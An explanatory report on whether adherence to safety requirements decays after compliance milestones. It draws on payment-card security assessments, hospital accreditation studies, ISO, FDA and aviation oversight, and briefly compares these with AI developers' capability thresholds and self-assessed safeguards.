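# Decay of safety practices after compliance milestones under competitive pressure

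## What a certificate or safety threshold shows

In many industries an organisation has to show at set times that it meets a safety or quality requirement, often through a certification audit or a regulator's inspection. Some companies have also written tests of this kind for themselves. A compliance milestone is a dated event at which someone judges that the organisation meets the requirement. Decay may follow, meaning that people keep to the unchanged requirement less than they did when the organisation passed. Competition is one reason to expect decay, because the money and working hours that maintain a safety practice could go into new products instead, and a rival may already be putting its own resources there. Much of the evidence comes from information security, drug manufacturing and aviation. The same worry now applies to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general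 AI models, since several of them have published thresholds at which they promise stronger protection.

### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland Payment Systems carried transactions between shops and banks, and in 2007 it was the sixth-largest handler of card purchases in the United States. Like every business that handles card data, it had to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of twelve requirements covering areas such as firewalls, stored data and software updates. An outside assessor confirmed its compliance in April 2008, according to Heartland's *Form 10-K/A (Amendment No. 2)*, its amended annual report for 2008. In January 2009, Heartland announced that criminals had planted software in its processing system during 2008, apparently to collect card numbers as transactions went through. Visa investigated, concluded that Heartland was breaking Visa's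 rules, and removed it from the public list of compliant service providers less than a year after the assessment.

Visa and Heartland disagreed about what had happened between Heartland's certification in April and the start of the intrusion in May. The blog post *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (Dissent, 2009) quotes a speech in which Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, blamed "the lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, replied that nothing significant had changed in the system during that time. A second post, *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant (update 1)* (Dissent, 2009), printed his reply and noted that Visa had not said publicly which requirements Heartland had failed.

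The Heartland breach may not be an example of decay. Heartland's staff may have let a practice slip within a few weeks of passing the April 2008 assessment, and only a lapse after that assessment would count as decay. The assessor may instead have missed an existing fault, or the standard may not have covered the weakness. Heartland pointed out that industry rules did not require encryption of card data in transit, which is where the thieves collected it. American Banker's *Heartland Back on PCI Compliant List* gave the official account, that the company met the standard in April 2008 and later fell out of compliance. Heartland passed its next annual assessment on 30 April 2009 and returned to the Visa and MasterCard lists, as Electronic Payments International reported. The following January it agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, under the terms announced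 in Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010).

Only a theft exposed Heartland's condition, but other firms learn of theirs from an interim assessment, a check partway through the life of a certificate. According to Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report* (2016), which draws on the telecommunications company's own work as a card-security assessor, the assessor lists every missing control at this check, and the firm usually repairs them before the formal annual validation. The annual certificate therefore describes a firm that has just made repairs. The interim check, which most of the companies in Verizon's 2015 sample failed, probably gives a better picture of a firm's ordinary condition, though even then the staff know that an assessor is coming.

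### A check on a date and an assurance over time

According to Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report*, a passed assessment proves only that the company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sites, devices and systems in the sample. Suppose that one payment terminal in twenty has a fault, and the assessor picks twenty terminals at random out of several thousand. The chance that all twenty are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an honest and competent assessor would pass the company on that point in more than a third of cases.

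In practice, people who rely on a certificate treat it as covering every day until the next check. A shop that chooses a processor from Visa's list wants to know whether its customers' card numbers will be safe next month. The list gives the processor's name and status but nothing about the state of its firewall since the assessor left. That assumption of continuing safety can be wrong from the first day. The grocery chain Hannaford Brothers was certified on 28 February 2008, one day after it learned that thieves were using card numbers from its network, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing. The retailer Target told the US Senate that it had held a certificate as recently as September 2013, a few months before it disclosed its own breach. Digital Transactions, a trade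 magazine, counted Target among a growing number of companies that had passed an annual inspection and reported a breach within the year.

Robert Russo, who directed the council that maintains the card standard, acknowledged at the 2009 hearing that a validation is a "snapshot in time." He compared real compliance to a feature film in which the company is compliant in every frame. He said a company could satisfy its assessor and fall out of compliance almost at once if staff stopped following the rules on logging, put off a software patch, or installed an untested program. Some of this is neglect and some is ordinary change in a busy computer network, and the certificate does not record either.

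The longer the interval between checks, the longer a failed control can go unnoticed. Suppose a control breaks at random, on average two years after its last repair, and stays broken until an assessor finds it. It will be out of order about 21% of the time if it is checked every year, and about 48% of the time if it is checked every three years. The longer interval alone accounts for the difference, even if everyone is as careful as before. A requirement with many parts is even less likely to be fully met at any given time. If twelve controls each have a 95% chance of working on a given day, independently of one another, all twelve work only 54% of the time.

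Russo and Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud control, also said that, to their knowledge, no company had ever been breached while in full compliance with the standard. If that is right, the standard is sound and the problem is that companies lapse between assessments. The claim needs some care, though, because the investigators who judged those companies arrived after the theft, knew that something had failed, and were looking for it. Such a search will find a missing control in many unbreached firms too. The claim would be much stronger if the same investigators had examined unbreached companies as thoroughly.

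Assurance that a safety practice continues after a milestone has to come from something other than the milestone. It can come from surveillance audits, which are shorter checks between full audits, or from continuous monitoring, in which instruments or staff measure the practice all or nearly all the time. A heavy penalty for lapses can also provide some assurance if lapses are likely to be detected.

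### Four kinds of milestone

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for management systems, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 27001 for information security. An organisation chooses and pays a private certification body to audit it, and the certificate lasts three years. *Surveillance visits vs. certification audits*, a guide from Advisera, a firm that sells compliance training and software, describes the audit cycle. At the first audit the management system may be only a few weeks or months old, so the auditor looks mainly at whether the documents, records and processes exist. The first audit therefore cannot show whether the system works. In surveillance audits, which follow at least once a year, the auditor spends less time on documents and more on daily work, checking whether staff record incidents, take the required measurements and correct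 faults, and whether senior managers care. A full recertification audit is due after three years.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug plants against its manufacturing rules and puts each inspection into one of three classes, rather than issuing a certificate of this sort. *Study* (Koon, 2025), a university news report on research into drug shortages, explains the classes. "No action indicated" means that the matter is closed, "voluntary action indicated" means that the FDA suggests improvements without requiring them, and "official action indicated" means that it requires them. Plants are typically inspected every year or two. A good result has no expiry date and remains the latest official assessment of the plant until the next inspection, however long that takes.

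In aviation the milestone is an approval to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airlines and the repair stations that maintain their aircraft. A certificate for a repair station in the United States stays valid until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. Because there is no renewal date, continued compliance depends on oversight after the approval. FAA inspectors plan their visits according to risk. Airlines remain responsible for maintenance they buy from others, and must run their own systems to monitor its quality. Repair approvals under European rules also have no end date, and the authority should normally review the whole organisation within two years.

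AI developers have a milestone of their own, the capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The procedure is roughly the same in each. The developer names a way in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most often by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks or by automating AI research, and describes the ability that would make this a real danger. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is a model that gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The developer tests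 its models for the ability it has described, ideally in a way that brings out the most they can do. If a model reaches the threshold, safeguards such as misuse filters and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) have to meet a higher standard. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment if the safeguards fall short, and eight set conditions for halting development.

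An ISO auditor certifies something good about an organisation, whereas a model that crosses a capability threshold has become more dangerous, which creates a duty for its developer. The developer reaches the compliance milestone later, when it decides that its safeguards are good enough for the model to go ahead. After that, the safeguards could decay, as could the testing it uses to determine when they are needed.

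The decision also takes more judgment than checking a list of firewall settings. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one of its thresholds for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Developers mostly judge themselves, though outsiders have gained some influence. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, to ask for external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This makes a voluntary promise a legal duty, though the developer largely writes its terms.

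| Milestone | Who sets the rule | Who checks | Who pays the checker | How often | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO management-system certificate | ISO | Private certification body | The organisation under audit | Full audit every three years, surveillance audit at least yearly | Compulsory corrections; suspension or loss of the certificate |
| FDA inspection | US law and the FDA | FDA inspectors | Taxpayers, and industry through fees to the agency | Typically every year or two | Compulsory improvements, warning letters, blocked imports or approvals |
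| Airline or repair-station approval | The aviation authority | The authority's inspectors; airlines also audit their contractors | Mostly taxpayers in the US; often fees from approval holders elsewhere | Continuing, by risk or on a set cycle | Fines; suspension or loss of the approval |
| AI capability threshold and its safeguards | The developer, within some legal limits | Mainly the developer, with some outside review | The developer | Around major releases, and at intervals in some policies | Delay to a model under the developer's own policy; civil penalties in California |

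The payment column matters because an ISO auditor who is too strict may lose the client to another certification body. A card-security assessor is in much the same position, but an FDA inspector doesn't depend on clients. AI developers' checks are the least independent, since for most of the process the developers write the rule, run the check and face the consequences of a bad result. Outsiders therefore have less reason to take the result on trust, though this doesn't prove that any developer judges itself leniently.

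Written penalties can also mislead, because an authority may rarely impose the heaviest one. South Korea runs a national certificate for information security and privacy, and its rules allow revocation when a holder falls below the criteria or seriously breaks the law. The online retailer Coupang obtained the certificate in March 2021, renewed it in March 2024, and later suffered a leak that affected about 37.55 million people. The responsible agency has only now begun proceedings to revoke the certificate, with a hearing due on 9 December 2026, as 안 (2026), in *[단독] 초유의 제재 나오나⋯쿠팡 ISMS-P 인증취소 절차 돌입*, reported for the news outlet iNews24. It would be the first revocation since the scheme took its present form in 2018, although several other certified companies have leaked personal data in that time. Coupang would lose the right to display the mark and to claim a reduction in fines for being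 certified, a modest loss compared with the fine of roughly 620 billion won it has already received for the leak.

### What remains to be established

Companies like Heartland and Coupang drew attention because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how common decay is. Finding that out requires measuring the same practice in many organisations, at the milestone and again later, in a way that distinguishes a real fall in adherence from a fault that was there all along. If adherence does fall, a regulator with few inspectors needs to know in which organisations and under what conditions, so it can decide where to inspect. The effect of competition needs separate evidence, because a firm under pressure from rivals may lower its standards after the audit, or may equally maintain them because its customers would leave after a scandal.

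The remedies also need testing. Surveillance audits and continuous monitoring are meant to cover the period between milestones, but they cost money that the organisation would rather spend elsewhere. Whatever the record in payment cards, medicines and aircraft turns out to be, it may not apply to AI developers, who set most of their own thresholds and whose products can change a great deal between checks.

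## Decay and what can be mistaken for it

Decay is a fall in adherence to an unchanged requirement, so it can happen only if staff followed the practice in their ordinary work when the organisation passed its milestone. Let a(t) be the share of occasions at time t on which people do what is required, for example the share of operations in which the surgeon marks the place to cut beforehand. Suppose the organisation passes at time t₀ and the requirement does not change. The practice has decayed by a later time t₁ if a(t₁) < a(t₀).

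Auditors estimate a(t) from a sample, and samples vary by chance. If a hospital's true compliance rate stays at 95% and an auditor draws 40 patient records at each visit, two successive results will differ by five percentage points or more about four times in ten. A fall between two small audits is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed their habits. Larger samples solve that problem, but they do not rule out five other explanations for a worse result.

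### Five look-alikes

An organisation can hold a certificate without ever having used the certified practices in daily work. This is symbolic implementation, and it differs from decay because the practices were never in regular use. Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, cite interview research suggesting that some Mexican hospitals met the criteria with equipment or staff that were mobile or shared with other hospitals. An inspector who later finds a borrowed machine missing may conclude that standards have fallen. Purchase records, staff rosters and machine logs from the months before the audit would show whether the practices had been in regular use. Researchers who survey ISO-certified firms check for this by asking about daily use.

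Staff may also work harder for a few weeks because they expect an inspector, and then return to their usual habits. Comparing the week of the visit with the following spring will then show a fall, even though the ordinary level has not changed. Distinguishing a temporary peak from decay requires measurements from well before the preparations began. If adherence returns to that earlier level, the visit produced a peak, and if it falls below that level, the practice has decayed. US nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a narrow window around the annual inspection. Payroll records, which cover the whole year, showed large drops in staffing at weekends, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). A peak can appear even when staff have no warning. Miller (2017) reported that patients treated in US hospitals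 during unannounced inspections had a slightly lower risk of death than those treated in the few weeks before or after.

A stricter requirement can turn a pass into a failure even when practice hasn't changed. In 2013 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals in England, changed its inspections. Previously, teams of two to five people spent two or three days checking 28 essential standards. Under the new regime, larger teams stayed longer, rated individual services and used more than 150 indicators. *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) lists the first ratings of 66 hospital trusts (the public bodies that run the hospitals) inspected in the regime's first year. Forty-one received "requires improvement" and seven "inadequate". Some of these 48 trusts may well have met the old standards a year or two earlier with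 the same level of care. Scoring the old and new evidence against a single version of the requirement would show whether they had.

The same trusts show the effect of choosing riskier sites to inspect. Eighteen of the 66 were in "special measures", a programme for failing trusts, compared with none of the 46 that had an old-style inspection and one of the 38 that had no inspection in that period. An agency that sends its inspectors where it expects faults will find more of them. Suppose 100 of a country's 1,000 factories have serious faults and the regulator can visit 100 factories a year. If it picks them at random, it will find about ten faulty ones. If better data double a faulty factory's chance of a visit, it will find about 20, and the published failure rate will double although no factory has changed. Following the same sites over time avoids this error, as does reserving some visits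 for a random sample.

Finally, the people who set a requirement may openly revise it. In late 2015, Denmark's health ministry decided to cancel the third version of its compulsory hospital accreditation programme because the ministry and the regional authorities thought public hospitals had little more to gain from it (Bogh 2017, *Accreditation and the Development of Process Performance Measures*). A hospital that then dropped a task required only by the programme broke no rule. Decay has still occurred if practice falls first and the organisation then relaxes the rule to match. An open revision can reduce safety as much as decay does, but outsiders can see it and object. The difference matters for AI developers because they can rewrite their own safety frameworks.

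### A model of decay and renewal

A simple model shows how far a certificate can drift from daily practice. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any data. Let c be adherence in per cent and t the number of months since the last visit:

c(t) = 60 + 35·exp(−t/12)

Adherence starts at 95% and falls towards a floor of 60%, which represents what people keep doing without outside pressure, perhaps because the software forces them to. The 35 percentage points above the floor shrink by the same proportion every month. Half of them are gone after a little over eight months, and about 13 remain after a year. Staff restore adherence to 95% before each visit. Ignoring the short time that repairs take, average adherence with visits T months apart is 60 + 35·(12/T)·(1 − exp(−T/12)).

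| Months between visits | Adherence just before renewal | Average over the cycle | What an auditor records on an announced date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| 12 | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| 36 | 62% | 71% | 95% |

The last column is the same in every row because staff who know the date can finish their repairs before the auditor arrives. The auditor samples honestly and records 95% each time, the same as for an organisation that never slips. With visits three years apart, adherence drops below 90% within two months and stays there until preparations for the next visit begin. An auditor who arrived on a random day would find 71% on average.

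Asking for past records helps only if they go back to before the organisation began preparing. An organisation that starts preparing four months before a compliance milestone can present four months of good records.

Even if adherence falls to a low floor, it may still be higher than it was before certification. Suppose adherence was 40% before the organisation first sought a certificate. After three years it has lost nearly all of the 35 points it can lose, but it is still more than 20 points above where it started. Whether an observer sees a loss or a gain depends on when they first measured adherence.

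### Monthly records from Abu Dhabi

If real organisations behaved like the model, their monthly figures would rise before each visit and fall after it, forming a sawtooth. Some hospitals audit their own patient records every month, and these audits can show whether this happens. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2014), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance*, followed a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi for 48 months from January 2009. Joint Commission International (JCI), an accreditation body with a three-year cycle, surveyed the hospital in December 2009. Each month, doctors who did not know the study's purpose checked a random 24% of discharged patients' records against 23 measures, such as whether a nurse had assessed each new patient within 24 hours.

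Devkaran and O'Farrell used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. Their equation was

Y = β₀ + β₁·(month) + β₂·(0 before the survey, 1 after) + β₃·(months since the survey) + error

where Y is the average of the 23 measures. Compliance rose by 2.19 points a month before the survey (β₁) and dropped by 3.95 points immediately afterwards (β₂), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.51 to 6.39. The last coefficient, β₃, was −2.16. Devkaran and O'Farrell describe it at one point as a monthly decrease in compliance, but in their equation it is the change in the slope. The slope after the survey was 2.19 − 2.16, or 0.03 points a month, which is practically flat. A real loss of 2.16 points a month would have removed 78 points in three years, whereas they found a long plateau and concluded that quality did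 not go on fading.

Some flattening was inevitable because compliance cannot exceed 100%, and the fitted line rises from 75.4% to roughly that level by the time of the survey. The line probably also overestimates the true peak, which would make the drop from that peak smaller than estimated.

But the average hides large differences between practices. Completed consent forms for anaesthesia and sedation fell by about 15 points after the survey, and explanations of the risks of anaesthesia fell by about 13. Initial nursing assessments barely changed from their starting level of 96%. Five of the 23 measures, including the share of operations without an infection, began above 98% and had almost no room to improve. Including them in the average makes a serious lapse in a few practices look like a mild one across the hospital.

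The two researchers later analysed the same hospital with 27 measures. Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a wider review of research on JCI. About three-quarters of the measures rose while the hospital prepared for the survey. After the survey, the trend worsened significantly in nearly half of them and improved significantly in only one. Three years later, performance was still about 90%, some 20 points higher than at the start of 2009.

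It is hard to say whether the drop after the survey was decay. JCI asks for a four-month record of compliance before it visits, so the staff had good reason to make a special effort that autumn. The figures also fell at once and then held steady, which in the model's terms means the hospital had a high floor and reached it quickly. That pattern fits the end of a temporary peak better than the gradual slide in the model.

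JCI did no monitoring there in the three years after the survey, so outside checks cannot explain the plateau. The hospital kept auditing about a quarter of its records every month, however. Those audits may have helped keep standards up, and a hospital that stopped measuring after getting its certificate might have done worse.

A second hospital in Abu Dhabi provides a better test for a sawtooth pattern because JCI surveyed it three times, in 2008, 2011 and 2014. *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, by Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues, followed this 650-bed public hospital for eight years. Average compliance on 27 measures was 89.2% before the first survey, then 95.2% after the first, 96.3% after the second and 97.4% after the third. There was no statistically significant drop after any survey. If compliance had fallen between surveys, it should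 have climbed again before those of 2011 and 2014, but Devkaran and colleagues found no such climb.

This is fairly strong evidence against regular decay and renewal at that hospital, at least on average. Month-to-month variation also shrank with each cycle, which the researchers take as a sign of greater reliability. Part of that decrease may have occurred because scores that average 97% have little room to vary. The researchers also cite an Australian and a Danish comparison in which unannounced surveys found no more failures than announced ones. Large peaks before a visit may therefore be less common in hospitals than the model suggests.

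Each of the Abu Dhabi studies covers a single hospital, with no unaccredited hospital for comparison, so a citywide improvement would look like an effect of accreditation. Nearly all their measures come from patient records. A nurse may reassess a patient's pain and forget to record it, or tick the box without reassessing the pain, and the audit result would be wrong in both cases. If staff take more care over paperwork when a survey is near, some of the rise and some of the drop came from changes in record-keeping rather than in care.

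Two of the researchers also had professional ties to the hospitals they studied. Devkaran worked in quality and patient safety for the group that owned the smaller hospital, and Samer Ellahham, who co-wrote the later study, worked in the same field at the larger one. Both papers declare no competing interests, and the first reports a drop that reflected poorly on the hospital. Still, both researchers had a professional stake in whether quality had improved. Independent studies of this kind are scarce. Vuohijoki and colleagues included 14 studies of JCI accreditation. Only four used interrupted time series, and three of those came from the Abu Dhabi group.

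### Denmark, England and Mexico

Denmark's programme became compulsory for all public hospitals in 2009, so Bogh could study a whole country. He tracked 25 hospitals for 269 weeks on 43 measures of whether patients with conditions such as stroke, diabetes and breast cancer received the recommended care. Because the hospitals had their surveys on different dates between May 2010 and June 2012, some other national event is unlikely to explain a change that coincides with the surveys.

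At the outset, a patient had about a 78% chance of receiving a recommended treatment. The odds rose by about 0.7% a week before the preparations and by about 0.9% a week in the six months up to the survey, a difference that could be due to chance. After the survey, they rose by about 0.3% a week, a figure I calculated by multiplying Bogh's estimates together. Bogh and his colleagues also concluded in *Improvement in quality of hospital care during accreditation* (2016) that care kept improving, but more slowly. This does not meet the definition of decay, because patients were still receiving better care than on the day of the survey.

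Even the slowdown may have had little to do with the surveys. In England, Castro-Avila and colleagues compared trusts inspected under a new regime with trusts that had no inspection between September 2013 and September 2014. In the inspected trusts, falls that injured a patient were declining by about 2 per 10,000 patients each month before the inspection and by about 0.4 afterwards. In the uninspected trusts, the decline slowed from about 2.5 to about 0.6 after November 2013, the month with the most inspections elsewhere. The estimates are rough, but they show how easily a general slowdown could be mistaken for an effect of inspection. Progress tends to slow anyway once the easier improvements are done.

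A comparison group can also change the conclusion about whether accreditation works. Six Danish hospitals had joined voluntary accreditation schemes before the compulsory programme. Between 2004 and 2008, the share of recommended care that their patients received rose by 9.9 percentage points, which would look like a success in a study of those six alone. In the 27 hospitals without accreditation, it rose by 13.7 percentage points. The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counts about three-quarters of the studies of performance measures as favourable, but favourable results from studies without comparison hospitals deserve some caution.

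The Mexican evaluation, by Gutiérrez and colleagues, used records from 2000 to 2017 for all public general hospitals. By the end there were 962, of which 542 were accredited. The study found no overall gain in quality. In hospitals run by the health ministries, deaths rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation, although one measure of bloodstream infection improved. Deaths may have risen because accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients. The researchers doubt this explanation, but they adjusted the death rates for age and sex, which leaves some differences in severity uncorrected.

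The evaluation measured patient outcomes, not whether staff kept to the accreditation criteria, so it cannot show decay. It does show that accreditation does not automatically produce a lasting gain like Abu Dhabi's. In Mexico, accreditation opened the way to public insurance money, but the money went to the state governments, and a hospital that passed had no guarantee of receiving more. The federal health ministry, which was also responsible for providing care, ran the assessments. States therefore had good reason to want the certificate, while hospitals had little reason to change their daily work, which would favour symbolic implementation.

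A drop after a milestone can therefore coexist with a lasting gain, as it did at the smaller Abu Dhabi hospital. Measurements starting in the month of the survey would have shown a fall there, while a comparison of the start of 2009 with the end of 2012 would have shown a rise of about 20 points. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Devkaran and colleagues averaged the whole preparation period and found a smaller gain, from 79.5% before the survey to 93% after it. Judging whether accreditation was worth the effort requires figures from before the preparations, but a patient who wants to know whether the hospital is still as careful as when it passed needs the level at the survey. Compared with that level, the hospital had become less careful with anaesthesia consent forms.

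## Payment-card security and software certification

The payment-card evidence covers hundreds of companies, but in much less detail than the Abu Dhabi studies of two hospitals. It comes mainly from Verizon, which has published analyses of PCI DSS assessments since 2010.

The standard's twelve requirements combine equipment with routine work. A company must install and maintain firewalls, replace default passwords and settings, protect stored card data, encrypt card data sent over public networks, and defend its systems against malicious software. It must also keep its software secure, limit access to staff who need it, identify each user, control entry to buildings, log activity, test its security regularly, and have policies that assign responsibility for these tasks. Version 3.2.1, which was in force from 2019 to March 2024, had 252 requirements under the twelve headings, with 417 test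 procedures, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

A company must have every applicable control in place to pass the annual validation. At the interim assessment, several months earlier, the assessor checks the same controls by inspecting settings, reading logs and scan reports, and interviewing staff. According to Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022), nearly all the companies in the data had passed a previous validation, so the interim result indicates how many had kept every control in place or had already repaired those that failed.

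The council that maintains the standard cannot supply its own figures. Its chief technology officer, Troy Leach, said in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (Goodspeed, 2018) that the council does not enforce compliance and had no view of the survey results.

### Interim results from 2014 to 2023

Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015) reports that about 20% of companies passed the interim assessment in 2014, almost twice the share of the year before. It also reports that 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after validation, but doesn't explain how the two figures relate. The 2024 edition extends the series to 2023 and adds the control gap, the average share of required controls that assessors found missing. Dividing that gap by the share of companies that failed gives a rough estimate of the average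 share of controls missing at a failing company.

| Year of assessment | Companies with every control in place | Controls missing, all companies | Controls missing, failing companies only (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 20% | – | – |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% | 13% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% | 13% |
| 2017 | 52.5% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% | 11% |
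| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% | 7% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% | 10% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% | 5% |

The later edition lists 52.2% for 2017, a trivial difference. Assessors have used version 4.0 of the standard since 2024, so later results would not continue the same series.

The headline figure counts a company as failing whether it lacks one control or a hundred. Failures were much more common in 2023 than in 2016 but also milder, with the average failing company lacking about 5% of its controls, down from about 13%. Card security appears to have improved slightly by the measure in the third column, although the second column alone would give the impression that it had collapsed.

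The lapses also cluster in particular companies. One in seven companies had everything in place, but only about one in 100,000 would have if each of the 252 requirements had an independent 4.5% chance of failing. Some companies are evidently good at keeping all their controls working, while others let many lapse at once.

### Whether the series is evidence of decay

The level of these figures matters more than their direction as evidence of decay. Almost every company had previously passed with all its controls in place. If those passes were accurate, a company missing a control at its next interim assessment had either let it lapse or added new systems without protecting them. Even in 2016, the best year, 45% of companies were missing at least one control. A compliance rate that stayed at 50% would be as much evidence of decay as a falling one, because each year's failures would have arisen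 since the previous pass.

The weak point in this evidence is the assumption that the passes were accurate. Assessors examine samples, so one may find a fault that the previous assessor missed simply by picking different machines. A company may also have repaired its controls only for the validation. Verizon describes organisations that attend to controls only at the end of the cycle to get a clean annual result, and Entrepreneur magazine reported from Verizon's 2015 findings that most companies tended to upgrade security only as the annual check approached. If so, many of the lapses may be a return to earlier, weaker security after a temporary improvement, rather than decay. Verizon has no measurements from before the preparations that could distinguish the two.

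The changes from year to year are harder to interpret, because each year's figure describes a different set of companies. Companies in Asia and the Pacific were far more likely than others to be fully compliant. Their share of the data rose from 9.3% in 2019 to 23% in 2020, while their rate of full compliance barely moved, from 87% to 85%. The rate in the rest of the world must therefore have risen from about 22% to about 31%. With the regional mix of 2019, the total for 2020 would have been about 36% instead of 43.4%, so about half of that year's recovery came from the change in the sample.

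The fall between 2017 and 2018 holds up better under the same correction. In 2017, 77.8% of companies in Asia and the Pacific were fully compliant, compared with 46.4% in Europe and 39.7% in the Americas, according to Help Net Security's *Full compliance with the PCI DSS drops for the first time*. The 2018 figures in Verizon's *Payment security compliance declines* are 69.6%, 48% and 20.4%, with the Middle East and Africa now counted with Europe. Weighting both years by the 2018 regional mix gives a drop from about 49% to about 39%, most of it in the Americas. But the 2017 data came from Verizon's own assessors, and for 2018 Verizon added clients of other assessment firms. The companies from the Americas in the two samples may have differed in ways the regional totals don't show.

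The samples also shrank. Verizon had 302 assessments for 2018, and American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* counted 334 reports for 2019. The percentages for 2022 are consistent with 11 fully compliant companies out of 34, and those for 2023 with nine out of 63. Even if the companies were chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 49% in 2022 and from 8% to 25% in 2023. These ranges overlap, so the fall to 14.3% may be partly due to chance.

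Version 3.2.1 of the standard applied throughout 2020 to 2023, so a stricter standard cannot explain that fall. Stricter requirements could have contributed to earlier changes, because the council issued several revisions between 2013 and 2018. Verizon suggests that moving to version 4.0 took up staff time and attention in 2023. If so, preparing for the next milestone may have drawn effort away from the controls the current one covered.

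Verizon's commercial interest also deserves some weight. It sells security assessments and consulting, and its summary, *Protect payment card data and your business* (2024), ends by inviting readers to contact a Verizon representative. Alarming figures help that business, and full compliance is the most alarming measure it publishes. The outside firms that contribute data sell assessments too. However, Verizon also publishes the control gap, which looks far less worrying, and states that "bias undoubtedly exists" and that it does not know what share of the world's assessments it covers. Many of its clients are large multinationals that can afford an interim assessment. Small shops, which often fill in a questionnaire instead of hiring an assessor, may comply better or worse than these clients.

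Verizon's series cannot show whether the same companies pass the interim assessment each year. If 30% passed every year, the same companies might always pass while the others never did, or each company might have a 30% chance every year. Researchers could distinguish these cases with a panel study, which examines the same companies repeatedly. After three years, 30% of companies would have passed every time in the first case, and under 3% in the second. A regulator facing a fixed group of poor performers could concentrate on that group, but if all companies lapse now and then, more frequent checks for everyone would make more sense.

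To estimate how long each kind of control usually lasts, the researchers would also need to test it soon after validation, preferably with an assessor the company had not hired. They would have to track companies that left the panel, because companies in trouble may be the most likely to drop out.

### Why security testing lapses most

Requirement 11, which covers regular security testing, had the lowest rate of full compliance of the twelve requirements in every year from 2014 to 2023. At the 2023 interim assessments, 47.6% of companies fully met it, compared with 90.5% for encrypting card data in transit. The most common single failure was in vulnerability scanning, in which software searches a company's systems for known weaknesses. Companies must scan every quarter, and 38.5% did not meet this rule. More than a quarter had no adequate inventory of the systems that the standard covers,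 and almost a quarter were behind with security patches. However, 96.9% had the required firewall software on portable computers and similar devices.

Quarterly scans are easier to neglect than encryption, which usually keeps working after the person who set it up changes jobs. Somebody has to remember each scan, make time for it and deal with the results. If each scan has a 90% chance of being on time, only 66% of companies will complete four in a row on time. Security Management's *Payment Problems* lists the reasons Verizon found for missed scans. Some companies wait until the month before a passing scan is due, then discover faults too complicated to fix in the 30 days allowed for serious ones. In others, responsibilities change hands and nobody oversees the work, or old equipment stays in use after its maker stops supporting it.

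In 2023, more than 15% of companies were not properly maintaining their antivirus software, although nearly all of them presumably had some.

Part of the contrast may come from how assessors test. They check a firewall's settings as they find them, so staff can correct a mistake the evening before the assessment, and the lapse may leave no record. For scanning, they ask for reports from the past four quarters, and a missed scan leaves a gap that staff cannot fill later.

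The low score for testing may not reflect decay in every case either. Only 40% of companies met this requirement at interim assessments in 2013, and 33% in 2014, when scores for the other eleven requirements rose. Given such poor results for so long, many companies may never have scanned regularly and may only have caught up before each validation.

### Breaches at companies that had passed

Verizon argues that these lapses help thieves. In 2015 it reported that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant at the time of the breach. In 2019 its head of security consulting, Rodolphe Simonetti, said that Verizon had never investigated a card-data breach at a compliant organisation, and concluded, "Compliance works!" Officials at the 2009 congressional hearing had made much the same claim.

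The absence of fully compliant companies among those breached does not show that compliance prevents breaches. Full compliance is rare, so most breached companies would fall short of it even if it gave no protection. If a thorough search on an ordinary day would find one company in ten fully compliant, and thieves chose their targets without regard to compliance, an investigator who examined 20 breached companies would still have about a 12% chance of finding none compliant. Coincidence would be a poor explanation for the same result across hundreds of cases, but there are other explanations besides protection.

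The standard is so broad that most successful intrusions will involve at least one lapse in compliance, such as a late patch or an unread log. The intruders may have caused the lapse themselves by installing software or switching off logging. Companies with capable security staff are also more likely both to comply and to stop an attack, perhaps through measures outside the standard. In that case, compliance would be associated with fewer breaches without causing the reduction.

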